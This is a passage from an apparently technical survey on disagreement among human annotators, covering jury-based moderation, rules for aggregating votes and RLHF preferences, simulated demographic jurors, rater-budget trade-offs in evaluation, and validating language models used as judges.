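The 13.6% of classifications that changed can't all be attributed to the moderators' choices, because the jury system also uses a different model. A jury with the same make-up as the original annotators would probably have changed some classifications too. Comparing the moderators' juries with this one would have shown how much their choices mattered.

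The model predicted the ratings of individual jurors in these juries much better than the standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05. But no comment in the dataset had ratings from twelve people, so the researchers could not check the juries' verdicts against those of real juries with the same make-up.

The study also did not measure whether users were more satisfied with the changed decisions. The researchers surveyed moderators and ordinary users about the legitimacy of a jury-based algorithm for the imaginary network, so none of them had experienced its decisions.

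### Other rules for the same votes

A platform can also change how it turns votes into decisions. In the first example, nine of the ten annotators called comment A toxic, four called B toxic and one called C toxic. Suppose two of the ten belong to a minority group, that both of them called A and B toxic, and that one of them was the annotator who called C toxic.

| Rule | Comments removed | Objections to comments left up | Objections to removals | Minority's agreement | Others' agreement |
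|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | 5 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| Remove if more than 20% object | A and B | 1 | 7 | 5 of 6 | 17 of 24 |
| Protect the worst-served group | A and B | 1 | 7 | 5 of 6 | 17 of 24 |
| Personal filters with perfect predictions | different for each reader | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Send B to three of the ten annotators | A, and B one time in three | 3.7 on average | 3 on average | 3.7 of 6 | 19.7 of 24 |

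Under the majority rule, five of the six objections come from people who wanted a comment removed. The 20% threshold reduces those five to one but raises objections to removals from one to seven. This is worthwhile for threats or incitement, where a missed comment can do serious harm, but not for mild rudeness.

A rule that protects the worst-served group leads to the same decisions here, but for a different reason. If the four people who objected to B had been one of the two minority members and three of the other eight, the 20% threshold would still remove it, but the worst-served rule would leave it up, because removing it would please only three of the eight. The worst-served rule also depends on which groups the platform recognises, and it can let a very small group overrule everybody else.

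Jury learning can give similar protection by assigning seats. For comment B, all minority jurors and a quarter of the others would vote "toxic", so a twelve-seat jury would need at least five minority jurors for a majority to remove it. The practitioner can see exactly how much extra weight the minority gets, but needs a separate threshold to account for how serious each kind of error is.

Personal filters avoid the conflict if the model can predict what each reader wants. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' data, and it predicted individual yes/no labels with 82% accuracy. Always answering "not toxic" would have been 71% accurate. Filters also can't help when the harm comes from other people seeing a post, such as one that reveals somebody's address.

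Platforms can instead refer contested comments to people. Koshy and colleagues simulated a system in which one person judges each comment and a model selects which comments get a second opinion. If the first two people disagree, a third decides. When just over 30% of comments got a second opinion, the final decisions matched the majority of all five raters almost as often as when every comment got one.

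The best method was to refer a comment to a panel when the first person's decision conflicted with the majority that the model predicted. Referring the most contested comments hardly helped. Panels correct unusual individual decisions, but they don't settle an almost even split or protect a minority. In the example, one randomly chosen annotator would go against the majority on comment A 10% of the time, but a panel of three never would. One annotator would remove comment B 40% of the time, and a panel would still remove it 33% of the time.

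The saving was smaller in a more realistic test. When crowd workers applied an actual rule against rudeness from a Reddit community, the system had to refer 60% of comments for review to get results close to those from reviewing them all. In interviews, moderators worried about the extra work and the delay, since a decision that takes three days may come after everyone has stopped reading the post.

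Many moderation cases already receive more than one opinion. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the post or comment 95% of the time, and human moderators usually restored it. Language models matched the final decision less often in disputed cases than in others. In practice, the last person to act on Reddit decides the outcome, and moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days' more experience than that colleague. These communities had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so disputes may be less common elsewhere.

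Few studies ask people how fair they find such rules. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), participants rated the fairness of recommendations made for a whole group from −3 to 3. Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the rules overall, but a language model that picked a rule for each group scored higher than majority voting, with an average of 0.82. People may judge the removal of their own posts differently, though.

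### Conflicting preferences in training language models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program learns the single scoring formula that best explains their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this as training for a "mythical user". They show that RLHF acts like a Borda vote, which picks the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, except that RLHF also keeps the chatbot close to its starting version.

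The answer that wins the most comparisons may not give people the highest average satisfaction, because a comparison records which answer somebody prefers but not how strongly. Suppose six people value answer X at 0.5 and answer Y at 0.4, while four value X at 0 and Y at 0.9. If everyone picks their favourite, X wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average value is only 0.3, while Y's is 0.6. The best possible average divided by the one achieved is called the "distortion", which here is 2.

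In Gölz and colleagues' model, people choose less consistently when they are nearly indifferent, so their comparisons give some information about how strongly they feel. A number β describes how sharply their choices respond to differences in value. They proved that some distortion is still unavoidable. In the worst case, RLHF's distortion is at least about β without the constraint and can grow exponentially with β when the constraint applies. The goal of an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, is a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. This method keeps the distortion to about β/2 with or without the constraint. These results describe the worst case, so they don't show how badly today's chatbots serve their users.

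Other researchers want to protect particular groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a model to maximise the satisfaction of whichever group it serves worst. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki compared this rule with averaging, with following the best-served group, and with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served poorly so far. They treated countries in an opinion survey as the groups and trained a small language model to predict each country's answers.

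With two of the measures Srewa and colleagues used as rewards, the adaptive rule scored about 0.99 on a fairness index where 1 means every group gets the same reward. A model that served every country equally badly would also score 1, so the index is meaningful only alongside the rewards. The researchers report that the rewards remained competitive. Programs that predicted each country's opinions produced the rewards, and nobody asked people in those countries whether they liked the results.

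Protecting the worst-served group also requires knowing which group that is. This is straightforward with labels, because the platform can count how often each group agrees with its decisions. A comparison between two answers shows only which one a person prefers, and they may like or dislike both. Different sets of rewards can therefore fit the same comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that only a weighted average of people's rewards always leads to the same best policy, whichever set the developer assumes. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group therefore has to make an extra assumption about how to compare people's satisfaction.

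According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), developers rarely use formal voting methods in RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that conflicting preferences are usually treated as noise around a shared truth, which is also the assumption behind majority labels. The choice of rule for combining preferences also matters when a finished chatbot makes a decision for several users. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three language models that could each apply two rules correctly when told to. The researchers varied who had the authority to choose the rule. How often the outcomes were consistent with a rule depended on the model and on the users' preferences.

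### Simulated jurors may misrepresent people

A simulated juror can be wrong about the person it represents, who never sees the verdict and can't correct it. An average error of 0.62 is large when the dividing line between toxic and acceptable is at 1. Averaging twelve jurors cancels out some of the errors, but not those that affect a whole group, and small groups are at particular risk. For example, the moderators gave non-binary jurors a much larger share of the seats than they had in the data, so a few real people had to represent a much larger part of the jury. The researchers left out about 4% of the seats because the dataset did not have enough people with the requested combination of traits.

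Telling a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman may be a poor substitute for asking annotators from that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this approach with 23 language models, comparing each model's predicted spread of ratings with the real group's on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For offensiveness, naming the group made instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, less accurate for several groups.

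| Group named in the prompt | Change in similarity to the group's real ratings |
|---|---|
| Black | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Women | −0.035 |
| Black women | −0.087 |

The models exaggerated differences or invented them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average, but naming the group raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments only 0.003 above the average, but naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.039. For politeness, naming a minority group did no such harm, and models without instruction tuning generally improved. The effect also depends on the kind of question. On opinion-survey questions, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that simulated Black personas came closest to real people's answers and White personas were furthest away.

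Jury learning is less exposed to this problem because it learns from each annotator's own labels. Gordon and colleagues likewise answer the objection that the method treats groups as uniform by pointing out that the system models individuals, draws different members each time and shows how far each juror is from the rest of their group. But the final verdict still hides disagreement within a group. If the Black raters who disagreed about reclaimed slurs in Chance and colleagues' study filled all twelve seats, they would still produce a single verdict.

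Choosing jurors by race or gender also assumes that these traits matter most, but beliefs mattered more than race in Sap and colleagues' survey. A practitioner could assign seats by beliefs or experience instead if the dataset recorded them. But such records create a privacy risk. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover private details, such as a juror's sexual orientation.

### Who should have the power to choose

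Jury learning leaves the choice of jury to the practitioner, who could exclude a group on purpose. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They reply that practitioners already make this choice when they hire annotators or download a dataset, usually without noticing. An explicit jury at least gives other people something to challenge. They recommend that organisations publish the jury's make-up and let the public try alternatives, and suggest that users could help choose the jurors. None of this is built into the method, so a company could keep its jury secret or use it to avoid blame for unpopular decisions.

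A published policy may be more legitimate than any vote. Users can read it before they post, and moderators can cite the rule a comment broke, whereas a simulated jury gives a verdict without reasons. A policy can also protect people from the majority. *Position* (2026) argues that AI developers should put a fixed minimum standard ahead of people's preferences, and accepts that this would rule out many things people want. One proposal is to base a chatbot's standards on a "constitution" drawn from public input, though *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that the existing process offers no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views.

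Even a detailed policy leaves some questions open, such as what counts as "excessive passive-aggression" under the Reddit rule in Koshy and colleagues' test. A platform could apply its policy to clear cases and use a jury for the rest, provided the jurors judge whether a comment breaks the rule. Kumar and colleagues' annotators gave their own views on toxicity, so a jury based on their labels would judge whether a comment is toxic instead.

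Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked 93 US Facebook users about decisions on nine highly contested posts. They told participants that each decision had been made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users, and combined five answers into a legitimacy score from 5 to 25. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to do best. The study described its juries as real people who discussed each case, so the result may not apply to simulated juries. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more to the score than who had made it.

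## Simulated evaluations: how many raters, how to combine them, and when a model can judge

After a company decides whose judgement its system should follow, it may still not know whether other people from the same groups would have given the same result. Repeating an evaluation with new raters would show this, but it is expensive. Researchers therefore draw new samples from ratings they already have, or simulate ratings by computer. They can then repeat the evaluation thousands of times and count how often its conclusion changes.

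The results follow from how the researchers assume raters behave. For example, if the simulated raters make their mistakes independently, the simulation can't show what happens when many real raters make the same mistake.

### More items or more raters

With money for 1,000 ratings, a developer can collect one rating for each of 1,000 comments, or ten ratings for each of 100. Let N be the number of items and K the number of raters per item. If a system's score is an average of individual ratings, its variance is:

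variance = σ²(items)/N + σ²(raters)/(NK)

Here σ²(items) measures how much the average rating differs from one item to the next, and σ²(raters) measures how much raters differ on the same item. The standard error is the square root of the measured score's variance. It is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited items and raters would give.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of comments like A, B and C from the first example, and 90%, 60% and 90% of people agree with the classifier's decisions on them. The classifier's true score is then 80%. The variance between items is 0.02, and the average variance among raters is 0.14.

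| Raters per comment | Comments | Variance from items | Variance from raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00014 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00020 | 0.00014 | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 0.00100 | 0.00014 | 3.4 points |

The variance from raters depends only on the total number of ratings, so it is the same in every row. The variance from items falls only with more items. One rater per comment is therefore the best choice for this kind of score. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same with real ratings. Studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable results than studies with half as many documents and two ratings for each.

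The calculation assumes new items are free. If each new item costs as much as c ratings, for instance because an expert has to write it, the best number of raters is the square root of c × σ²(raters)/σ²(items). With the variances above and c = 4, that is about five.

It also assumes that a different person gives each rating. If the same five people rate everything, their habits affect the whole result. Suppose raters' individual rates of agreement with the system have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five raters, this alone creates a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many comments they read. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took such habits into account when comparing systems on DICES and a toxicity dataset. The p-values rose, meaning that the differences between systems could more easily be due to chance,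 and it took more ratings to get a significant result. This analysis requires a record of which person gave each rating, which many public datasets leave out.

### Why majority scores are different

When developers score a system against a majority vote, the number of raters also changes what the score measures. In the earlier example where 60% of people call each comment toxic, a system that labelled every comment toxic would match the majority of five raters only 68% of the time. Adding raters would move that figure towards 100%, whereas adding comments would only make it more precise. To measure how often a system matches the majority of the whole population, a developer therefore needs many raters for each contested comment.

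One rater per comment instead gives a precise estimate of how often individuals agree with the system. Agreement with individuals and agreement with the majority can favour different systems, as in the earlier example where system X agreed more often with individuals and system Y with the majority. Collecting one rating for each of a million comments would only make it more certain that X scores higher with individuals.

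If both measures favour the same system, however, small panels can be an efficient way to identify it. On comments that divide people 60 to 40, a system that sides with the majority leads one that sides with the minority by 20 points with one rater per comment, and by about 30 points with three. But on the same budget, three raters per comment can cover only a third as many comments, which makes the random error about 1.7 times as large. The lead is only 1.5 times as large, so the extra raters make the better system slightly harder to identify.

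### The "Forest vs Tree" simulations

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested many ways of dividing a budget between the number of items and the number of ratings per item. They based their simulations on real data, including Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey, the 350 DICES conversations, and D3code's offensiveness ratings from 21 countries.

The simulation has four steps:

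1. For each item, the program draws a true distribution of opinion, such as 70% "toxic", from a formula fitted to one of the datasets.
2. It draws K human answers from that distribution.
3. It draws K answers from model A, which follows the same distribution, and K from model B, which follows a mixture of that distribution and random noise.
4. It compares both models with the human answers, and checks whether A's lead is larger than would be expected if the two models were equally good.

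The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 500 ratings per item. They compared several metrics. For accuracy, they checked whether the most common of each model's K answers matched the humans' most common answer. They also measured the Manhattan distance between each model's distribution of answers and the humans', which they call total variation. The table gives the smallest budget at which A's lead was statistically significant when B's distribution was 30% noise, and the number of ratings per item that worked best.

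| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Manhattan distance: total ratings | Manhattan distance: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

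Accuracy mostly worked best with one or two ratings per item, and the Manhattan distance with dozens or hundreds. To see why, suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, model A says "toxic" 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time. If each model answers about a hundred times, both majority votes will almost always be "toxic", so accuracy can't distinguish the models. The Manhattan distance can, but it needs many answers to tell 70% from 60%.

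The same pattern appeared when Pandita and colleagues simulated toxicity ratings with a budget of 2,500. A had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating per comment, 56% with 25 and only 23% with 250. B wasn't more accurate in all the others, since two models tested on ten comments will often tie. On the Manhattan distance, A scored better in 86%, 77% and 87% of simulations, respectively.

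Pandita and colleagues conclude that collecting more ratings per item is often more effective than collecting more items, and that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough to account for disagreement. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget. But 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per tweet cover one. So few items can be enough in a simulation because the program adds the same kind of noise to every item, so a few represent them all. A real system may handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments are too few to reveal that difference.

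The best number of ratings also depends on the statistical method. The researchers calculated confidence intervals, the ranges within which the difference between the models probably lies. For the Manhattan distance on the toxicity data, the intervals were narrowest with five ratings per comment, which would allow 200 comments for the same budget. For DICES and D3code, seven ratings were best. A developer who wants to know how much better one system is would therefore choose a very different design from one who only wants to know whether it is better.

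Korn and Welty, who co-wrote the paper, present the framework as a "roadmap" for building reproducible benchmarks in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). The exact numbers are not ready for that use. The researchers could not afford to collect new ratings to test their recommendations, and they tried only one kind of noise. The simulated models also give as many answers as there are raters, whereas many classifiers give the same answer every time. The more general finding, that the metric should be chosen before the number of raters, does not depend on these details.

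### Rankings that depend on one vote

Developers often compare several systems, and changing the raters can change the ranking. Suppose five people judge a chatbot's answer, and three call it correct while two call it wrong. By majority vote, the answer gets full credit. But of the ten possible three-person panels drawn from those five, three would have called the answer wrong, and its credit would have dropped from 1 to 0 although nobody changed their mind. If two chatbots have nearly the same score, a few such changes can reverse their order.

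Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a scoring method intended to make rankings less sensitive to the choice of annotators. Like the Dawid–Skene model, it estimates each annotator's error rates and uses them to calculate the probability that an answer is at each level of quality. A Dawid–Skene analysis usually ends by picking the most likely level. STABLEVAL instead gives each answer its expected credit:

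credit = sum over levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

If the levels "wrong", "partly correct" and "correct" are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and an answer has probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, its credit is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75. Picking the most likely level would give it a credit of 1. A system's score is the average credit of its answers.

Bonagiri and colleagues measure a method's stability by ranking the systems using all the annotators, ranking them again using a random subset of a fixed size, and comparing the two rankings by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings score 1, and reversed ones −1. Three systems form three pairs, so if one pair is in the opposite order, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The method's stability is its average tau over many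 random subsets.

A majority-vote ranking can be perfectly stable even when some items were decided by a single vote, because a changed label affects the ranking only if the systems' scores are close. The paper argues that even one such item makes perfect stability impossible, but its own results include a counterexample. In QAGS, a dataset of judgements about whether summaries are factually accurate, three people gave a yes/no answer on each sentence. They disagreed on 34% of the sentences, so each of those was decided by a single vote. The majority ranking still never changed, because one of the two systems scored 0.74 and the other 0.49.

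The researchers also argue that STABLEVAL's scores stop depending on the choice of annotators as the number of items grows, provided the statistical model is correct. A simple case suggests that this holds for the ranking but not the scores. Suppose half of all answers are correct, each annotator is known to be right 80% of the time, and a system answers correctly 90% of the time. The system's expected score is 0.64 with one annotator per answer and 0.76 with three. When there is little evidence about an answer, the method pulls its credit towards the average for all systems, which makes good systems look worse and bad ones look better but leaves their order unchanged.

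### STABLEVAL's results

Bonagiri and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators, where they knew each system's true score. They compared it with majority voting and with a Dawid–Skene analysis that picks the most likely level. In the table, the error is the mean squared difference from the true score, multiplied by 1,000.

| Labels per item | Error: majority | Error: Dawid–Skene | Error: STABLEVAL | Stability: majority | Stability: Dawid–Skene | Stability: STABLEVAL |
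|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

With three labels per item, a common number in practice, STABLEVAL's scores were less accurate than those from majority voting, although the paper's text describes the method as consistently better. The pull towards the average may explain the lower accuracy. STABLEVAL's rankings were slightly more stable than those from majority voting but no more stable than those from Dawid–Skene, so expected credit brought no measurable improvement over the older model.

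Adversarial annotators made more of a difference. When they made up 40% of the simulated annotators, the error was 8.42 for majority voting, 5.54 for STABLEVAL and 3.47 for Dawid–Skene. Even then, majority voting ranked the systems correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL.

The researchers then used four real datasets to measure how much each system's rank varied when the annotators changed. A lower number means a more stable ranking.

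| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Items with unanimous labels | Majority | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

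STABLEVAL was the most stable method on one dataset and the least stable on another. MSLR, with 39 summaries and two annotators, is too small to support strong conclusions. On MT-Bench, STABLEVAL and majority voting ranked all six chatbots in the same order when every annotator took part.

The MT-Bench result has another weakness. Its annotators compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted each win, tie or loss into "correct", "partly correct" or "wrong". A mediocre answer can beat a bad one and lose to a good one even if the annotators agree about all three. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore probably comes from the pairings, and the method would count it as annotators' mistakes. Bonagiri and colleagues tried six versions of the conversion and found that only the top two chatbots ever changed places, so the ranking doesn't depend much on how they counted ties. But all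 six versions label each answer without accounting for the answer it was compared with.

The experiments also did not compare STABLEVAL with the simplest alternative, scoring each answer by the share of annotators who approved of it. That method has no threshold either. In the example with five annotators, it would give the answer a score of 0.6, and the average over all ten panels of three would also be 0.6. Without this comparison, they can't show whether modelling annotators' errors is worth the extra complexity.

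STABLEVAL still assumes that every item has one correct level that nobody can see, so, like the Dawid–Skene model, it treats a consistent difference of opinion as unreliability. In the earlier example with Ann, Ben and Cat, it could produce a very stable ranking by ignoring Cat every time. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that misusing the method could hide real minority views, and that a stable ranking is not necessarily fair.

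### Forced choice and reasonable answers

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge the outputs of other systems. They usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with gold labels from human raters. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this comparison can lead developers to choose the wrong judge, because most rating tasks make people pick one answer even if they consider several reasonable.

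They call the usual question a forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which a rater marks every answer they find reasonable. A rater who thinks a comment is toxic if sincere and harmless if it is a joke could mark both "toxic" and "not toxic". The annotators who built VariErr had a similar option.

Suppose 20% of raters choose "toxic" when they have to pick one answer, but 60% would mark it as reasonable. Everyone who picks "toxic" presumably finds it reasonable, so the other 40% of raters who find it reasonable must come from the 80% who pick "not toxic". Half of that 80% would therefore also accept "toxic". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this proportion β, so here β is 0.5.

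A developer who has only the forced choices can't work out the 60%, because very different groups of raters would produce the same 20%.

| Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Share of the "both" group who pick "toxic" | Pick "toxic" | Find "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0% | none in this group | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
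| 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

In each row, the share who pick "toxic" is the share who find only "toxic" reasonable plus a fraction of those who accept both answers. That is one equation with several unknowns, so recruiting more people would not show which row is right, just as it would not separate slips from opinions. Here, repeating the question would not reliably help either, because someone who accepts both answers may pick the same one every time.

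The two kinds of rating can lead to opposite decisions. A platform would remove this comment if its rule is to remove anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, but would keep it if the rule requires half of raters to choose "toxic".

### How two measures can rank judges in opposite orders

Take the raters in the middle row and two automated judges, each asked the same question many times.

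| | Picks "toxic" | Marks "toxic" as reasonable | Marks "not toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Judge 1 never marks both answers as reasonable. It has no error on forced choices, but on response sets it is off by 40 points for "toxic" and 10 for "not toxic". Judge 2's response sets reflect the same ambiguity as the human raters', so it has no error on that measure. But it always picks "toxic" when it marks both answers as reasonable, which puts it off by 40 points on forced choices. A platform that removes comments if at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would make the right decision with judge 2 and the wrong one with judge 1.

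Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks. The tasks included judging whether summaries were fluent, relevant or factually consistent, and whether comments were toxic. They measured how well each model did two jobs that a developer might give a judge, rather than agreement itself. One was to filter outputs, where a good judge makes the same decisions as the human raters would. The other was to estimate what share of a system's outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

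In the latest version of the paper, judges selected by standard forced-choice methods did up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. That figure is the maximum across a larger set of tasks and models than in the first version, so losses on most tasks were presumably smaller. The first version included a separate case study in which five models judged toxicity in the Civil Comments dataset, and the standard method selected a judge that did 34% worse.

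The models also differed in how they dealt with ambiguity. In the earlier version's experiments on whether summaries were fluent, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across the judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing the wrong judge added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may handle ambiguity differently, but a developer can check by giving a judge both versions of the question.

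### What the human raters would have said

Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets in these experiments because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed different values of β for people, in the same range as those they had measured for the models, and calculated what the response sets would have been. They also kept β the same for every item in a task, although real raters would surely accept both answers more often for a sarcastic comment than for a death threat. The experiments therefore show how large the problem would be at a given level of human ambivalence, but they do not measure that level.

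Part of the advantage of response sets also comes from the design. The researchers defined a correct filtering decision by the share of raters who find an answer reasonable, which favours a measure based on the same shares. That definition suits a developer who wants to catch anything that people could reasonably call toxic, but it is less suitable for a platform that wants to follow its users' overall judgement. In the example, removing the comment would go against the 80% who chose "not toxic" when they had to decide.

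Guerdan and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem where possible by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, so a forced choice loses no information. Developers who already have a large set of forced choices can ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 such pairs were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets. This assumed that all raters resolve their doubts in the same way, which the researchers accept may not be true.

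If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing full distributions instead of majority labels. In the earlier version's experiments, the best such measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's answers from the human ones. It did nearly as well as response sets until β reached 0.2 to 0.3. The divergence in the opposite direction worked less well. The measure also requires a judge that can reproduce the split in people's opinions, which language models often do poorly.

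### The alternative annotator test

A developer who has picked the best available judge still needs to know whether it is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators who have labelled the same sample of items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Cat.
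2. For each item, check whether the model or Cat agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the model's success rate is higher than Cat's minus a margin, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin is included because a developer may accept slightly worse labels from a model, which is cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They tried the procedure on ten datasets with six language models and found that models could replace the annotators in some cases but not others.

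Suppose the sample has 100 items. The model agrees better with the others on 20, Cat does on 25, and they tie on 55. The model's success rate is 75% and Cat's is 80%, a difference of 5 points with a standard error of 6.7. The model passes against Cat with a margin of 0.2, but with a margin of 0.1 the developer would need more items to show that the model is close enough.

Depending on the margin, a much worse judge can pass. Suppose every item has a correct label, three experts each get 95% of the labels right, the model gets 80% right, and all of them make mistakes independently. Each expert's success rate is then 13.5 points higher than the model's. Given enough items, the model passes with the margin for experts, although it makes four times as many mistakes as each of them.

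Careless annotators make the test easier, as they do for survey equivalence. If the three people are right only 70% of the time, the same model's success rate is 4 points higher than theirs, and the model passes even with no margin if the sample is large enough. The test shows whether a model is as good as the people who took part, so developers need separate evidence that those people were good at the task.

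When annotators have different opinions, the test favours a model that agrees with the larger group. On comments D to G in the earlier example, Ann and Ben gave the same labels and Cat often differed. A model that always copied Ann would tie with Ann and Ben and beat Cat, so with enough similar comments it would pass against all three. Replacing the panel with this model would remove Cat's point of view. To detect this, a developer could check how often the model agrees with each annotator, or with each group of annotators if the dataset records their backgrounds.

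The test usually relies on forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues' objection applies to it too. Judge 1 in the earlier example would look like a typical human rater, even though it misses the ambiguity that most raters' response sets would reveal in some comments.

Finally, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that language models used as judges gave inconsistent ratings when asked to rate the same text again. A model that narrowly passes the alternative annotator test on one run might therefore fail on the next. Running the judge several times on each item costs far less than recruiting more people. It shows whether the result depends on random variation in the model's answers, but not whether another set of human annotators would have led to the same conclusion.

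## Studies of users and of systems in realistic use

Annotators usually label an item without knowing the system's answer, whereas users see that answer first and may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. Users may also care about things that no label records, such as whether code will be easy to maintain. Researchers can study these reactions by showing people a system's decisions, or by tracking what happens to its output when somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

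### Equal accuracy can feel unequal

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested whether people notice some mistakes more than others. They used sentences from people describing either a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy, so they knew which product was meant even when a sentence was vague. First, 54 crowd workers sorted 129 sentences by product. The researchers then picked sentences at three levels of difficulty, based on how many workers sorted them correctly: easy (all workers), difficult (70–80%) and "impossible" (40–60%).

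They randomly divided 225 other people into five groups of 45. Each person saw 30 sentences, each with a product label, said whether each label was correct, and then estimated how many of the 30 were correct. The researchers had written the labels by hand to control where the mistakes appeared, and did not tell participants who or what had chosen the labels.

| Sentences | Mistakes | Actual accuracy | Labels participants accepted | Accuracy they estimated |
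|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of each kind | 8, on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| 10 of each kind | 8, on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| 10 of each kind | 8, on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| 10 of each kind | none | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| 30 easy | none | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Participants perceived the three imaginary classifiers with 73% accuracy as significantly different. They also thought that a perfect classifier had made about five mistakes when a third of the sentences were impossible to sort. The gap between accuracy and perception comes from uncertainty and disagreement about the sentences, since the accuracy score left out nothing else that participants had to judge.

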